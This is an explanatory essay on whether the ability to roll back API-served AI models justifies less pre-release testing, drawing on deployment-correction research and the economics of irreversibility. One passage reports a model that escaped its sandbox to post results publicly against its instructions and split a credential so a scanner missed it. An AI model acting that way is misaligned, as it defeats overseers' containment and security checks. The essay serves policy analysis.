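# Does the ability to roll back an API-served AI model justify lighter precaution before release?

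## What can a developer take back when it serves a model through an API?

Some companies publish their large AI models as files that anyone can download, run and alter. Others keep the files on computers they control and sell access over the internet, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. A company that keeps the file can still change the model after release, restrict who uses it, or switch it off. Some people argue that such a company can therefore release a model with less testing and weaker proof of safety than a company that publishes the file. Whether they are right depends first on what a developer can take back, how quickly, and who loses out when it does.

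### How a hosted model answers a request

The file holds the model's weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as the numerical parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts its training text well. When someone types a question into a trained language model, the computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can do all this without the developer's help or knowledge.

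An API-served model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, and users reach it only by sending requests. An application programming interface (API) is a fixed format in which one program sends a request to another and receives a reply. The customer's program sends some text along with a key that identifies the account, and the host returns the model's answer and usually charges by the token. Chat websites work in much the same way, except that the company also builds the page where the user types. Running a large model takes expensive machines, so many users would rather rent access from a company that pays for them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from Meta, needs at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, before the cost of the servers around them.

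A request goes through several steps that the customer doesn't see. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, runs it through a hidden procedure that may include pre-processing, one or more language models and post-processing, and then outputs text. The details vary between companies, but typically the server first checks the key against its account rules, including whether the customer has access and how many requests it has sent in the past hour. The server then puts the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, in front of the customer's text. A safety classifier, a smaller AI system separate from the main model, scores the request and may block it. Routing software sends the request to a particular version of the model, the weights produce an answer, and another classifier may screen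 the answer before the server sends it. The developer can also keep a record of the exchange and search it later for signs of abuse.

A developer can intervene at any of these steps without the customer's cooperation, and at most of them without changing the weights. Solaiman and colleagues list unannounced model changes among the risks of APIs. Being able to make such changes is a nuisance for anyone who builds on a model, but it also lets the developer repair it.

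### The five deployment corrections

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the fullest account of these interventions. It adapts the incident-response practice of cybersecurity teams to AI models. A deployment correction is any change a developer makes after release to reduce harm, and the paper lists twenty in five groups: limits on users, on frequency of access, on features and on uses, and shutdown. It gives no times for the individual measures, but the part of the system that has to change gives a fair idea of how fast each one is.

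A developer can limit who uses a model by changing its account rules. It can block a customer by internet address or verified identity, and that customer's next request will fail. It can also restrict access to a list of approved customers, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest where the abusers are numerous or unknown. Either change should take minutes once the developer knows whom to exclude, but finding that out may take much longer because some forms of misuse are difficult to detect, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. A ban affects ordinary users only if it hits the wrong person, which sometimes happens. The same report warns that enforcement can hinder useful safety research, presumably because a researcher probing a model for weaknesses looks much like an attacker. An approved list shuts out every legitimate user who isn't on it.

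The developer can also limit how much a model is used, by capping the number of prompts a customer may send in an hour, the number of calls the model may make to other software, or the total number of users or applications. Changing a cap is about as quick as blocking an account. A cap doesn't stop any single harmful answer, so it suits harms that grow with volume, such as the mass production of misinformation. It also restricts everyone who uses the model heavily, including those who have done nothing wrong. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly cap at customers' request, which makes it practical for the first time to run the model as an agent that works through long tasks alone. Journalists then discover that political operatives are using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old cap for all customers except those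 it has already approved as safety-critical, such as emergency services, and lifts the restriction several months later.

Limits on features are the most varied kind of measure, and how quickly a developer can impose one depends heavily on the limit. Some are server settings that the developer can change quickly. It can shorten the context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once), reset conversations after a certain number of exchanges, or withdraw fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own data. These changes can disrupt customers' work. For instance, a shorter context window breaks any application that relies on prompts above the new length.

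A developer can change how it filters outputs by adjusting the safety classifier or the simpler pattern-matching rules that run beside it. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a commercial filtering platform from its builders' point of view. They can quickly send out signatures, which are patterns that match a known attack, without waiting for the lengthy quality checks that a full release of their detection system requires. They also run a new version of the filter in the background alongside the old one, move customers across gradually, and go back if something breaks. Their main concern is that an update could unexpectedly change what the filter flags and interrupt customers' work. Ordinary users mostly notice filters when they block something harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filters as very effective against accidental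 harm and misuse, but notes that they need extra computing power and remain vulnerable to some attacks.

The slowest measure in this group is removing the dangerous ability itself, which requires new weights. The developer has to train the model further, then check that the change worked and broke nothing else. O'Brien and colleagues expect this to take time and a lot of experimentation. They add in a footnote that the most familiar technique, training on human ratings of the model's answers, steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not really delete the ability to produce them. A developer might also rewrite the system prompt, which is not among their twenty measures. That takes very little time, but such instructions probably restrain a determined user less than a filter does.

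A developer can limit how its model is used by changing the contract to forbid high-stakes applications, such as self-driving cars, and reserving the right to penalise customers who ignore the ban. It can publish the new rule in a day, but enforcing it requires identity checks and monitoring to establish who the customers are and what they do with the model. The developer can also change the server to cut the model's connection to outside tools, so that the model can no longer browse the web or operate other software. Replacing the general model with narrower versions trained for particular jobs takes longer because it involves new weights. A ban mainly burdens customers in the forbidden field, while removing tools burdens everyone who has built on them.

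The most drastic correction is to shut the model down. The developer can take it off the market, cut the power to the machines that run it, destroy the weights, or commit not to release it again until an independent review approves. Withdrawal, meaning an end to all access, can be technically very quick, because the server need only refuse every request. It took longer in the two real cases for which O'Brien and colleagues give times. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientific text, after three days. Those times include noticing the trouble and deciding what to do, which probably took up most of them. Both models were also so new that hardly anyone depended on them. Shutting down an established model can have severe consequences, and O'Brien and colleagues think that in certain industries a sudden shutdown could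 lead to deaths. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists shutting a model down without disrupting the services built on it as an unsolved problem.

Rollback, which replaces a released version with an earlier one, is not listed separately among the twenty measures, but it comes up as a way to soften a withdrawal. In one example, a developer finds that somebody has used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. Until it fixes the problem, it lets only safety-critical customers keep the new model and moves everyone else to the previous generation. If the older version is still running somewhere, this requires little more than a change in routing. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes a complication for AI software in general. A developer that restores an old model may also have to restore old versions of the components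 that model depends on, so it needs a record of the whole configuration and should treat that as the unit to roll back. For a language model, the configuration would plausibly include the system prompt and the classifiers. After a rollback, users lose whatever the newer model did better, and some of their prompts may no longer work as intended.

The quick corrections generally leave the weights unchanged, so the model keeps the dangerous ability and the developer only adds a barrier to using it. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish containment, which limits the damage from an incident (by disabling an account, say), from remediation, which removes its cause. A developer can often contain a problem long before it can remedy it. Automatic triggers can speed up containment further, for example by suspending service when the share of unsatisfactory answers passes a set level. But if the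 developer sets that level too low, false alarms will take the model away from people who need it.

### Why none of this works on downloaded weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights for download, making it an open-weight model, users do not need the developer's server and so bypass every step at which the developer could have intervened. The developer cannot enforce account rules or usage caps on a copy running on someone else's machine. It may supply a safety classifier with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that anyone who holds the model can trivially disable the classifier. Owners can also alter the weights. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

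In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and went back to the previous version after outsiders found the new one excessively flattering. OpenAI has also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. It has no comparable way to reverse that release. Taking down the download page would make the model harder to find but would not affect the copies people already have.

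A developer that publishes a model's weights also can no longer see how people use the model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), it can neither detect patterns of abuse nor trace a particular misuse back to its source. So even if some means of correction existed, the developer would often not know there was anything to correct. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places models on a spectrum from purely internal use to unrestricted download, and draws the decisive line at the point where the weights become public. Even after that, large models need large computers, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could identify and switch off a harmful copy running on their machines. Cloud companies could not do this to people who own the hardware they need.

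### What weakens control over hosted models

O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models whose access the developer, or another company further up the chain, still controls. They consider the restrictions largely unenforceable for openly released models. If an intruder copies the weights, the developer likewise can no longer correct the stolen copy. Even without theft or publication, the ordinary business of selling access can leave the developer with incomplete control.

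Distribution through cloud companies can limit what a developer can take back. Solaiman and colleagues found that third parties offered API access to both GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, alongside the developers' own services. If a cloud partner only passes requests on to the developer, the developer's corrections also reach the partner's customers. If the partner runs its own copy of the weights, the developer has to get the partner to act, and may not see the misuse unless the two companies share data. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want contracts that require such partners to carry out the developer's corrections. They also point out that a cloud company may be able to remove a model entirely but unable to restrict particular features, which would leave it with only the most disruptive option.

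Customers who build products on a model want it to stay the same, and a developer may promise them a fixed version for some period. Reuel and colleagues note that shutting down a model, or modifying it to correct a problem, conflicts with the stability that customers and researchers rely on. For example, a scientist cannot repeat an experiment on a model that no longer exists. Fixing the newest version also does not fix the older ones that the developer has promised to keep available, so it has to correct each version separately or break its promise. Service contracts may add penalties for downtime or deadlines for restoring service. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for emergencies, so that developers are not pressured to put a dangerous model back on the market.

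Access is also harder to withdraw when people use a model through a customer's application. A company that builds a tutoring service on the model may have many thousands of users, while the developer may see only one account. The developer can block that account, which cuts off everyone, or ask the company to find the offender, but it cannot easily block one person it has never identified. As more such applications are built, withdrawing a model harms more people who had no part in the problem. O'Brien and colleagues would require customers in critical fields to keep a fallback ready, whether an older model, conventional software or human staff. They concede that some customers will not do so properly, even if the contract requires it, and they worry that developers will become less willing to withdraw a model as more products depend on it.

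### The argument for lighter precaution

Pre-deployment precaution means whatever a developer must do or show before it releases a model. This includes testing for dangerous abilities, building safeguards, proving that the model is safe enough, and delaying or withholding the release if the proof falls short. Zhang lists three main kinds of test for the most serious misuse: automated assessments, attempts by experts to draw out harmful behaviour, and trials that measure how much a model improves what people can do. O'Brien and colleagues treat deployment corrections as a second layer of defence, for dangers that this earlier work misses or that appear only once people use the model in new ways.

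The argument for lighter precaution starts from the widely shared view that testing before release cannot find every danger. A developer cannot recall published weights if the tests missed something, so it must establish safety as well as it can beforehand. Zhang makes this point about open-weight models, arguing that everything done before release matters more because release is irreversible. A developer that serves its model through an API can watch how people use it and respond to problems by tightening a filter, restricting a feature, rolling back to an earlier version or withdrawing the model. A mistake then does harm only until the correction takes effect, so its expected harm is lower, and the developer learns things from real use that no test would have shown. Testing and delay also keep a useful model from people who would benefit from it. On this view, an API-served model needs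 less testing and weaker proof of safety before release than an open-weight model with the same abilities.

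## Why would being able to reverse a release justify less care before it?

The argument for lighter precaution began in economics, with the study of irreversible decisions. Delaying such a decision leaves time to find out whether it is a mistake. People have less reason to wait when they can undo a decision, and they may learn more by going ahead.

### The value of keeping options open

Suppose a government can build on an unspoilt valley now or wait ten years. Building now brings a net gain of $10m in the first ten years. After that, there is an even chance of a further gain of $60m or a loss of $50m, depending on how highly people come to value unspoilt land. The government will know which after ten years. If it builds now, its expected gain is 10 + 30 − 25 = $15m, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favours building. If it waits, it gives up the first $10m but builds only if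 it would gain the $60m, so its expected gain is $30m. Waiting is therefore the better choice, even though building now has a positive expected gain.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea behind this example. Economists call the extra value of waiting "quasi-option value", which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the valley example it is $25m, the expected loss that the government avoids by finding out first. Waiting has this value only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is something to learn in the meantime. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested the idea in an experiment and found strong support for it. People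 who expected more information before their next choice kept more options open.

Suppose the government could demolish the buildings and restore the valley at no cost. It would build at once, collect the first $10m, and keep the buildings only if the news was good. Its expected return would be $40m, more than it would get by waiting. Publishing a model's weights resembles building permanently, while releasing a model through an API resembles building with the option to demolish. On this reasoning, a developer that keeps the weights private has less to gain from holding a model back.

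That conclusion depends on the demolition restoring the valley completely. If it left damage worth more than $20m, waiting would be the better choice again. Calling a decision reversible is therefore too crude in most cases. The online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far a decision's effects fade once people stop causing them and how far people could actively undo them.

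### When the prospect of learning favours caution

Economists later found that the effect is less general than it looks. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compared decision-makers who face the same uncertainty but expect to learn different amounts before their next choice. Those who expect to learn more are less inclined to commit if the first choice is all or nothing and also determines the second. Epstein got a similar result for a planner who can pave over farmland but cannot turn a highway back into a farm.

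In the case of personal savings, Epstein found that people with low risk aversion save more when they expect to learn more about investment returns, while people with high risk aversion save less. Money spent now can't be invested later, which gives people a reason to save until they know more. But better information also improves their prospects, which gives them a reason to worry less and spend more today.

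Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) used the same method in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* to examine the precautionary principle. In the version that governments adopted at Rio, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious and irreversible environmental damage. Gollier and his colleagues considered a substance that people enjoy using but that may turn out to be toxic, with damage proportional to the total amount used. If people expect scientists to establish how toxic it is, they have a reason to use it freely in the meantime, because they can cut back once they know. But how much they use later will then depend heavily on what the scientists find, which makes the future more uncertain, and people may want to hold back today to prepare for that.

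Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitude to risk. If v is the value they get from consumption, economists measure risk aversion as A = −v″/v′ and prudence as P = −v‴/v″. Prudence reflects how much more people save when their future becomes riskier. In the cases that Gollier and colleagues could settle, the prospect of learning reduces early use only if P is greater than 2A. For a common family of value functions, this requires relative risk aversion below one, and they report published estimates ranging from 0.1 to 100. So we can't tell from the theory alone whether expecting to learn more should make people more careful or less.

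Irreversibility has a separate effect. When Gollier and colleagues added the condition that people cannot remove the substance faster than it decays naturally, people had a further reason to hold back. In one simulation, better information cut early use from 10 units to 4 without this condition and to less than 2 with it. When prudence is too low, the two effects oppose each other, and better information can raise or lower early use overall.

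Economists still disagree about how much to rely on the irreversibility effect. Gollier and Treich, in a book chapter, conclude that the advice to preserve flexibility under uncertainty has a "weak economic basis" because other effects can outweigh the irreversibility effect. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists have recognised, though it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

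Publishing a model's weights is close to Epstein's all-or-nothing case, where the result is clear, so a developer that expects to learn more about its model should be slower to publish. There is no equally clear result for a release through an API, where harm can build up while the developer is learning. Whether the prospect of learning from real use justifies less care depends partly on how much harm the developer can still prevent once it has learned.

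### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply these ideas to generative AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some of the sectors that have adopted it may then be unable to switch back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the more confident people become that none is coming. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

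In their model, a sector should adopt the new technology when

gain today > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The loss if stuck includes the continuing damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. If η were zero, the right-hand side would be zero, and the sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that η is above zero, but this limiting case is probably the best theoretical support for lighter precaution. This case relies on the strong assumption that a sector that can switch back does so the moment disaster strikes and suffers no damage. The model therefore leaves out delays in noticing the problem and harm that is already complete by the time the sector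 switches back.

Their own example of irreversibility involves ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI keeps. They suggest that once secondary schools have adopted it, rolling back its use may be impossible, even after the harm to students' learning becomes clear. OpenAI could switch the model off, but students used to such help would presumably find it elsewhere. A developer can therefore reverse a release without reversing the change in behaviour that followed.

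Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities. In their model, this means that when the potential damage is large, a faster-improving technology should, after some point, spread more slowly. If the same holds for AI models, the case for relying on a developer's ability to correct a release weakens unless that ability improves as its models do.

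They also assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, however few sectors use the technology, and this matters a great deal for the choice between testing and releasing. According to Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption about development. But if people can learn only by going ahead, waiting teaches them nothing. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the case for waiting can then disappear even when the decision is irreversible, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

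Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes this point about AI. His model has two periods. In the first, a planner acting for society decides how widely to adopt AI, and the wider the adoption, the more likely it is that any harm will come to light. Call the benefit of full adoption b in each period, the damage D if AI turns out to be harmful (D is larger than b), the probability of that μ, and the weight on the second period β. If the planner can reverse the decision, adopting fully is worth

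b − μD + β(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The third is the benefit of carrying on if no harm appears. If harm does appear, the planner stops, and the second period brings neither benefit nor damage. Full adoption is therefore worthwhile when μ is below (1 + β)b / (D + βb). (Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the expression above leads to a plus.)

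If D is four times b and β is 0.9, the planner should adopt fully when the probability of harm is below 39%, compared with 25% if there were nothing to learn. If the decision were irreversible, the limit would be 15%. This supports early release through an API, since use reveals the harm and reversal keeps it from continuing. But the planner still suffers all the damage of the first period. If D were a hundred times b, the limit would be 1.9%, against 1% with nothing to learn. Reversibility then nearly doubles the acceptable risk, but someone must still establish before release that the probability of harm is below 1.9%, which is largely the purpose of testing.

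### What a test is worth with and without rollback

A simple calculation can separate the harms a developer can stop after release from those it cannot. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose that a new AI model has a serious fault with probability p. If the developer releases it with the fault, there are three kinds of harm. The first builds up at h dollars a day for as long as the faulty model stays in use. The second is one-off harm, K, which is complete before any correction could arrive, however quick. The third is further harm, C, from copies that people go on using after the developer has acted. If the developer has published the weights, the daily harm continues for the model's whole useful life, T, and the copies certainly persist. A faulty release then costs

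hT + K + C

With an API-served model, the daily harm lasts only for the exposure window, L, which is the time from release until a correction takes effect. Copies may still persist, with probability q, if someone has stolen the weights or used distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers so that it acquires some of the same abilities. A faulty release then costs

hL + K + qC

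Suppose a test before release would catch a fraction d of faults, and the developer would fix every fault it caught. The test prevents a faulty release with probability p·d, so it is worth p·d·(hT + K + C) for published weights and p·d·(hL + K + qC) for an API-served model.

Suppose p is 5% and d is 50%, so the test prevents one faulty release for every forty models. Suppose also that the daily harm is $1m, the useful life is 365 days and the exposure window is 4 days, a little longer than Meta took to withdraw Galactica. The remaining numbers depend on the kind of harm.

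| Harm from a faulty release | Worth of the test, weights published | Worth of the test, API-served |
|---|---|---|
| Daily harm only (K = 0, C = 0) | $9.1m | $0.1m |
| Daily harm and one-off harm (K = $2bn, C = 0) | $59m | $50m |
| Daily harm and harm from copies (K = 0, C = $1bn, q = 0.3) | $34m | $7.6m |

Being able to correct the model lowers the value of the test by p·d·(h(T − L) + (1 − q)C). This expression leaves out the one-off harm K because a correction does nothing to prevent it. The reduction is therefore $9.0m in both of the first two rows, which is almost all of the test's value in the first row but only about 15% in the second.

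Suppose the test costs $5m. If the only harm is daily harm, a developer should run it before publishing weights but can reasonably skip it for an API-served model. This would apply to tests for faults such as excessive flattery, if the harm comes mainly from many people using the faulty model for a long time. If one-off harm is possible, the test is worth about ten times its cost even for an API-served model. With copies, the test is still worth running before either kind of release, but a $10m test would be worth running only before publishing weights.

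Supporters of lighter precaution can fairly reply that the second row assumes far too high a probability of disaster. If one model in ten thousand had a fault that could cause $2bn of one-off harm, preventing that harm would add only $0.1m to the test's value. For a $5m test to break even at that level of harm, the probability would have to be 0.5%. The calculation therefore supports lighter precaution for models that are very unlikely to help anyone cause a disaster. A developer that wants to rely on it needs some evidence that its model is of this kind, which can come from cheap tests or experience with similar models but not from the ability to make corrections after release.

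The exposure window in the formula is also an average over all faults, including those nobody notices. Suppose the developer corrects 90% of faults after 4 days but never discovers the other 10%. The average window is then about 40 days, and counting only daily harm, the test is worth about $1m, ten times as much as before. The test would still be worth nine times more if the weights were published. But a developer that estimates its exposure window from only the faults it has found will underestimate it.

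The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), treats irreversibility and catastrophe as separate reasons for precaution. The expected-loss calculation handles irreversibility well enough but may give too little weight to catastrophe. Multiplying a loss by its probability makes a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2tn equivalent to a certain loss of $2bn. Many people would pay more to avoid the $2tn risk, much as they pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. Acemoglu and Lensman also leave out this aversion to risk, since they assume a risk-neutral planner. Including it would make tests for very large one-off harms more valuable, almost equally so for published and API-served models.

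### Developers who rely on rollback may test less

The calculation treats the probability of a fault as fixed, but a developer that knows it can correct its mistakes may skip the test or build the model less carefully, letting more faulty models reach the public. Economists call the general problem moral hazard, in which people take more risks when something protects them from the consequences.

If faults cause only daily harm, the developer saves money by testing less and society loses little. Even if carelessness made every model it released faulty, the expected harm would be only $4m per release. Published weights would cause $9.1m of expected harm even after testing, because the test misses half of all faults.

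The comparison reverses when the harm is one-off. The expected harm from an API-served model is $100m if its developer skips the test because it is counting on rollback, compared with $59m from testing the same model and then publishing its weights. A hosted model can therefore be more dangerous than a tested open-weight model if its developer has become careless. In the case with copies, which falls in between, expected harm is $15m for the untested API-served model and $34m for the tested weights. The API-served model stays safer unless carelessness raises the probability of a fault from 5% to more than 11%.

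A developer also has a reason to test too little if others suffer most of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt a new technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. One of their examples is disinformation on social media, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Gollier and Treich (2003) likewise argue that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy.

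Rollback can make this worse by leading a developer to skip a test that is still worthwhile for society. In the case with copies, suppose the test costs $5m and the developer pays for a fifth of any harm. Before publishing weights, the test would save the developer $6.8m, so the developer would run it. Before an API release, the test would save the developer only $1.5m, so the developer would skip it, even though it would save society as a whole $7.6m.

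Defenders of lighter precaution can answer that the problem here is harm the developer does not pay for, which regulators can address directly. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each sector could align firms' choices with what is best for society. Where regulators cannot set such taxes, they can improve matters by banning the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, are less confident about taxes because regulators cannot observe how risky developers expect their systems to be. They propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and controlled experiments, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

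Both remedies require the regulator to know a good deal about the risk. If it doesn't, a fixed minimum of testing has an advantage, because the developer's confidence in its corrections does not affect how much testing it must do. Gollier and colleagues make a similar suggestion at the end of their paper, proposing as a research topic that the precautionary principle may protect society from opportunistic decision-makers it cannot monitor properly. A minimum that covered every sort of fault would be expensive. By the figures in the table, a minimum would do the most good for one-off harm, where rollback gives a developer almost no sound reason to test less.

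### Delay has costs too

The calculation above leaves out the benefits people miss while a developer tests a model. Gans emphasises the existing evidence of substantial benefits from AI, particularly for less skilled and less experienced workers, while many of the harms remain uncertain. He also worries that regulation, or even the prospect of it, could discourage innovation. He cites a study by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law.

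To compare this cost with the value of a test, suppose that a model brings benefits of $1m a day and that users never recover the days they lose to a delay, because a better model will replace it on a fixed date. If there is only daily harm, the test justifies a delay of about nine days before publishing weights but less than three hours before an API release, so a month of testing would be too long for either. With harm from copies, the figures are about 34 days and eight days, so a month of testing would be worthwhile only before publishing weights. With one-off harm, they are 59 days and 50 days, so a month of testing would be worthwhile before either kind of release.

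Some harms from delay are as irreversible as those that precaution aims to prevent. A patient who dies before a useful diagnostic tool is released can't benefit from it later. Sunstein points out that precautions can themselves cause irreversible losses. Gollier and colleagues describe a climate model by the economist Charles Kolstad in which a society invests in pollution control, then learns that the damage is small and can't quickly recover its money. In that model, this is enough to make precaution the wrong choice. So a developer can't justify a delay merely by pointing out that release might have irreversible effects. It has to compare the likely losses from releasing and from waiting, including the possibility that waiting will miss an opportunity altogether.

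A delay costs less if it only postpones benefits than if it destroys them. If the model would still have a full year of use after a month's delay, users receive the same benefits a month later, and the cost is much smaller than $30m. Acemoglu and Lensman find that short delays matter little for the total value of a fast-growing technology, since most of its benefits lie in the future. But they measure value by the output of the whole economy, which leaves out the harm to a patient who needed the tool during the delay.

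Delay also helps only if somebody uses the time to learn something. If d is zero, the test in the calculation is worth nothing, however dangerous the model, and so is a waiting period without testing. If a fault shows up only in real use, a developer may never find it without releasing the model, and Gans's argument for early release is most persuasive in that case. But if the fault could cause one-off harm, that harm may be the first sign of it. The developer would then need another way to look for the fault before opening the model to everyone, even if that way is slower and less informative than real use.

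## Do developers and governments ask less of models they can withdraw?

In theory, a developer that can correct its model after release may reasonably test less beforehand for some kinds of harm. Developers and policy writers seldom say this outright. Most who think reversibility matters argue either that hosting a model is a useful safeguard or that publishing its weights calls for extra care. Neither claim shows how much care a hosted model needs.

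### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) made an early and detailed case for hosting as a safety measure. Shevlane defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer designs to prevent harmful use and to stop users from getting round the restrictions by altering or copying the system. The restrictions need not be part of the model. A developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet users and turn away anyone who plans to use the model that way.

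Shevlane's argument depends on a model's weights being both information and a tool. Anyone who has the weights can use the model for anything, whereas a host can let people use the model without giving them the weights. He uses DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, to show why a developer can't solve the problem by publishing only part of the information. Its builders worried that it often produced offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't use the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

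Shevlane also worries that nobody can take back published information, because a technology's effects are hard to predict and its dangers may grow as other technologies appear or more people try to misuse it. The argument for lighter precaution starts from the same concern, but Shevlane doesn't conclude that a hosted model needs less work before release. He treats his controls as an addition to careful design, and some of the controls on his main example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models, applied before a customer could use the model. OpenAI approved users individually and sorted proposed applications into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those it would assess case by case.

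Hosting gives the developer a lot of power, and Shevlane considers the objection that a company selling AI services can't be trusted to decide who may use what. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that publishing weights lets people use a model as they like but gives them no say in how others use it. This is a fair reply to the complaint about power, but it doesn't help much with safety until someone sets such rules, because without them a host corrects its model only if it wants to.

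### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's stated approach comes closer to the argument for lighter precaution. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (early 2025), OpenAI explains that it once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any mental task) to arrive in a sudden jump. It therefore treated its early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant, and at first withheld GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, for fear of malicious use. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and thinks the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from how people use the current one. Under this approach, which it calls iterative deployment, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

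Gans's model gives this some support, since it shows that early use can be worthwhile when use reveals the harm. But OpenAI does not present iterative deployment as a reason to skip tests, and the same post describes assessments before and after release. OpenAI also expects developers who share weights to consider how a malicious person could realistically modify the model.

Some critics think the doctrine lowers the bar anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its safety history and argued that the post subtly favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His concern is that if releasing a model is itself a way to make AI safer, a developer needs a strong reason to hold the model back, when it might otherwise have needed a strong reason to release it. OpenAI can keep running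 all its tests and still lower the bar by demanding more alarming results before it stops a release.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods, which the company had made available to some staff. In one task, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results to GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox (the sealed environment meant to keep it off outside systems), and posted its work publicly. Another time, it split an access credential into two pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures,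 and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can halt the model, before restoring limited access.

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer must combine testing with monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. It adds that tests before release "remain essential", which makes rollback a supplement to testing, not a substitute. The episode is reasonable evidence that supervised use reveals faults that tests miss, though the account comes only from OpenAI and concerns a small group of its own staff. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but it couldn't take back the model's method, which other people had already seen and six later record-breaking entries credited. The method was a better way to train a small language model and hurt nobody, but more dangerous information could spread in the same way.

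### Asking more of weights that nobody can recall

Because published weights can't be recalled, many people want developers to take more care before releasing them. In *Beyond the Binary*, the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show that doing so is safe. Under this approach, most models could stay freely available. Developers could let only researchers with verified credentials download a more dangerous but scientifically useful model, and might never be able to publish the most dangerous models safely.

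The think tank's main reason is that weights come with "no undo button". It adds that people who fine-tune a model for innocent purposes sometimes weaken its safety training by accident, and that standard tests often don't detect this. It concedes that nobody has yet seen catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model. But if developers wait for proof of danger, it may arrive after millions of people have the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also raises the concern that release is irreversible, while recognising how much these models help researchers and people with few resources.

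Neither document argues that a hosted model therefore needs less precaution. *Beyond the Binary* notes that even heavily protected hosted models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, reviewed open-weight models under President Biden's executive order on AI. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government gather evidence and judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of hosted models and other tools. The agency accepted that a developer can't recall published weights but didn't think this alone justified restricting them. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

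### The case against judging a model by how it is released

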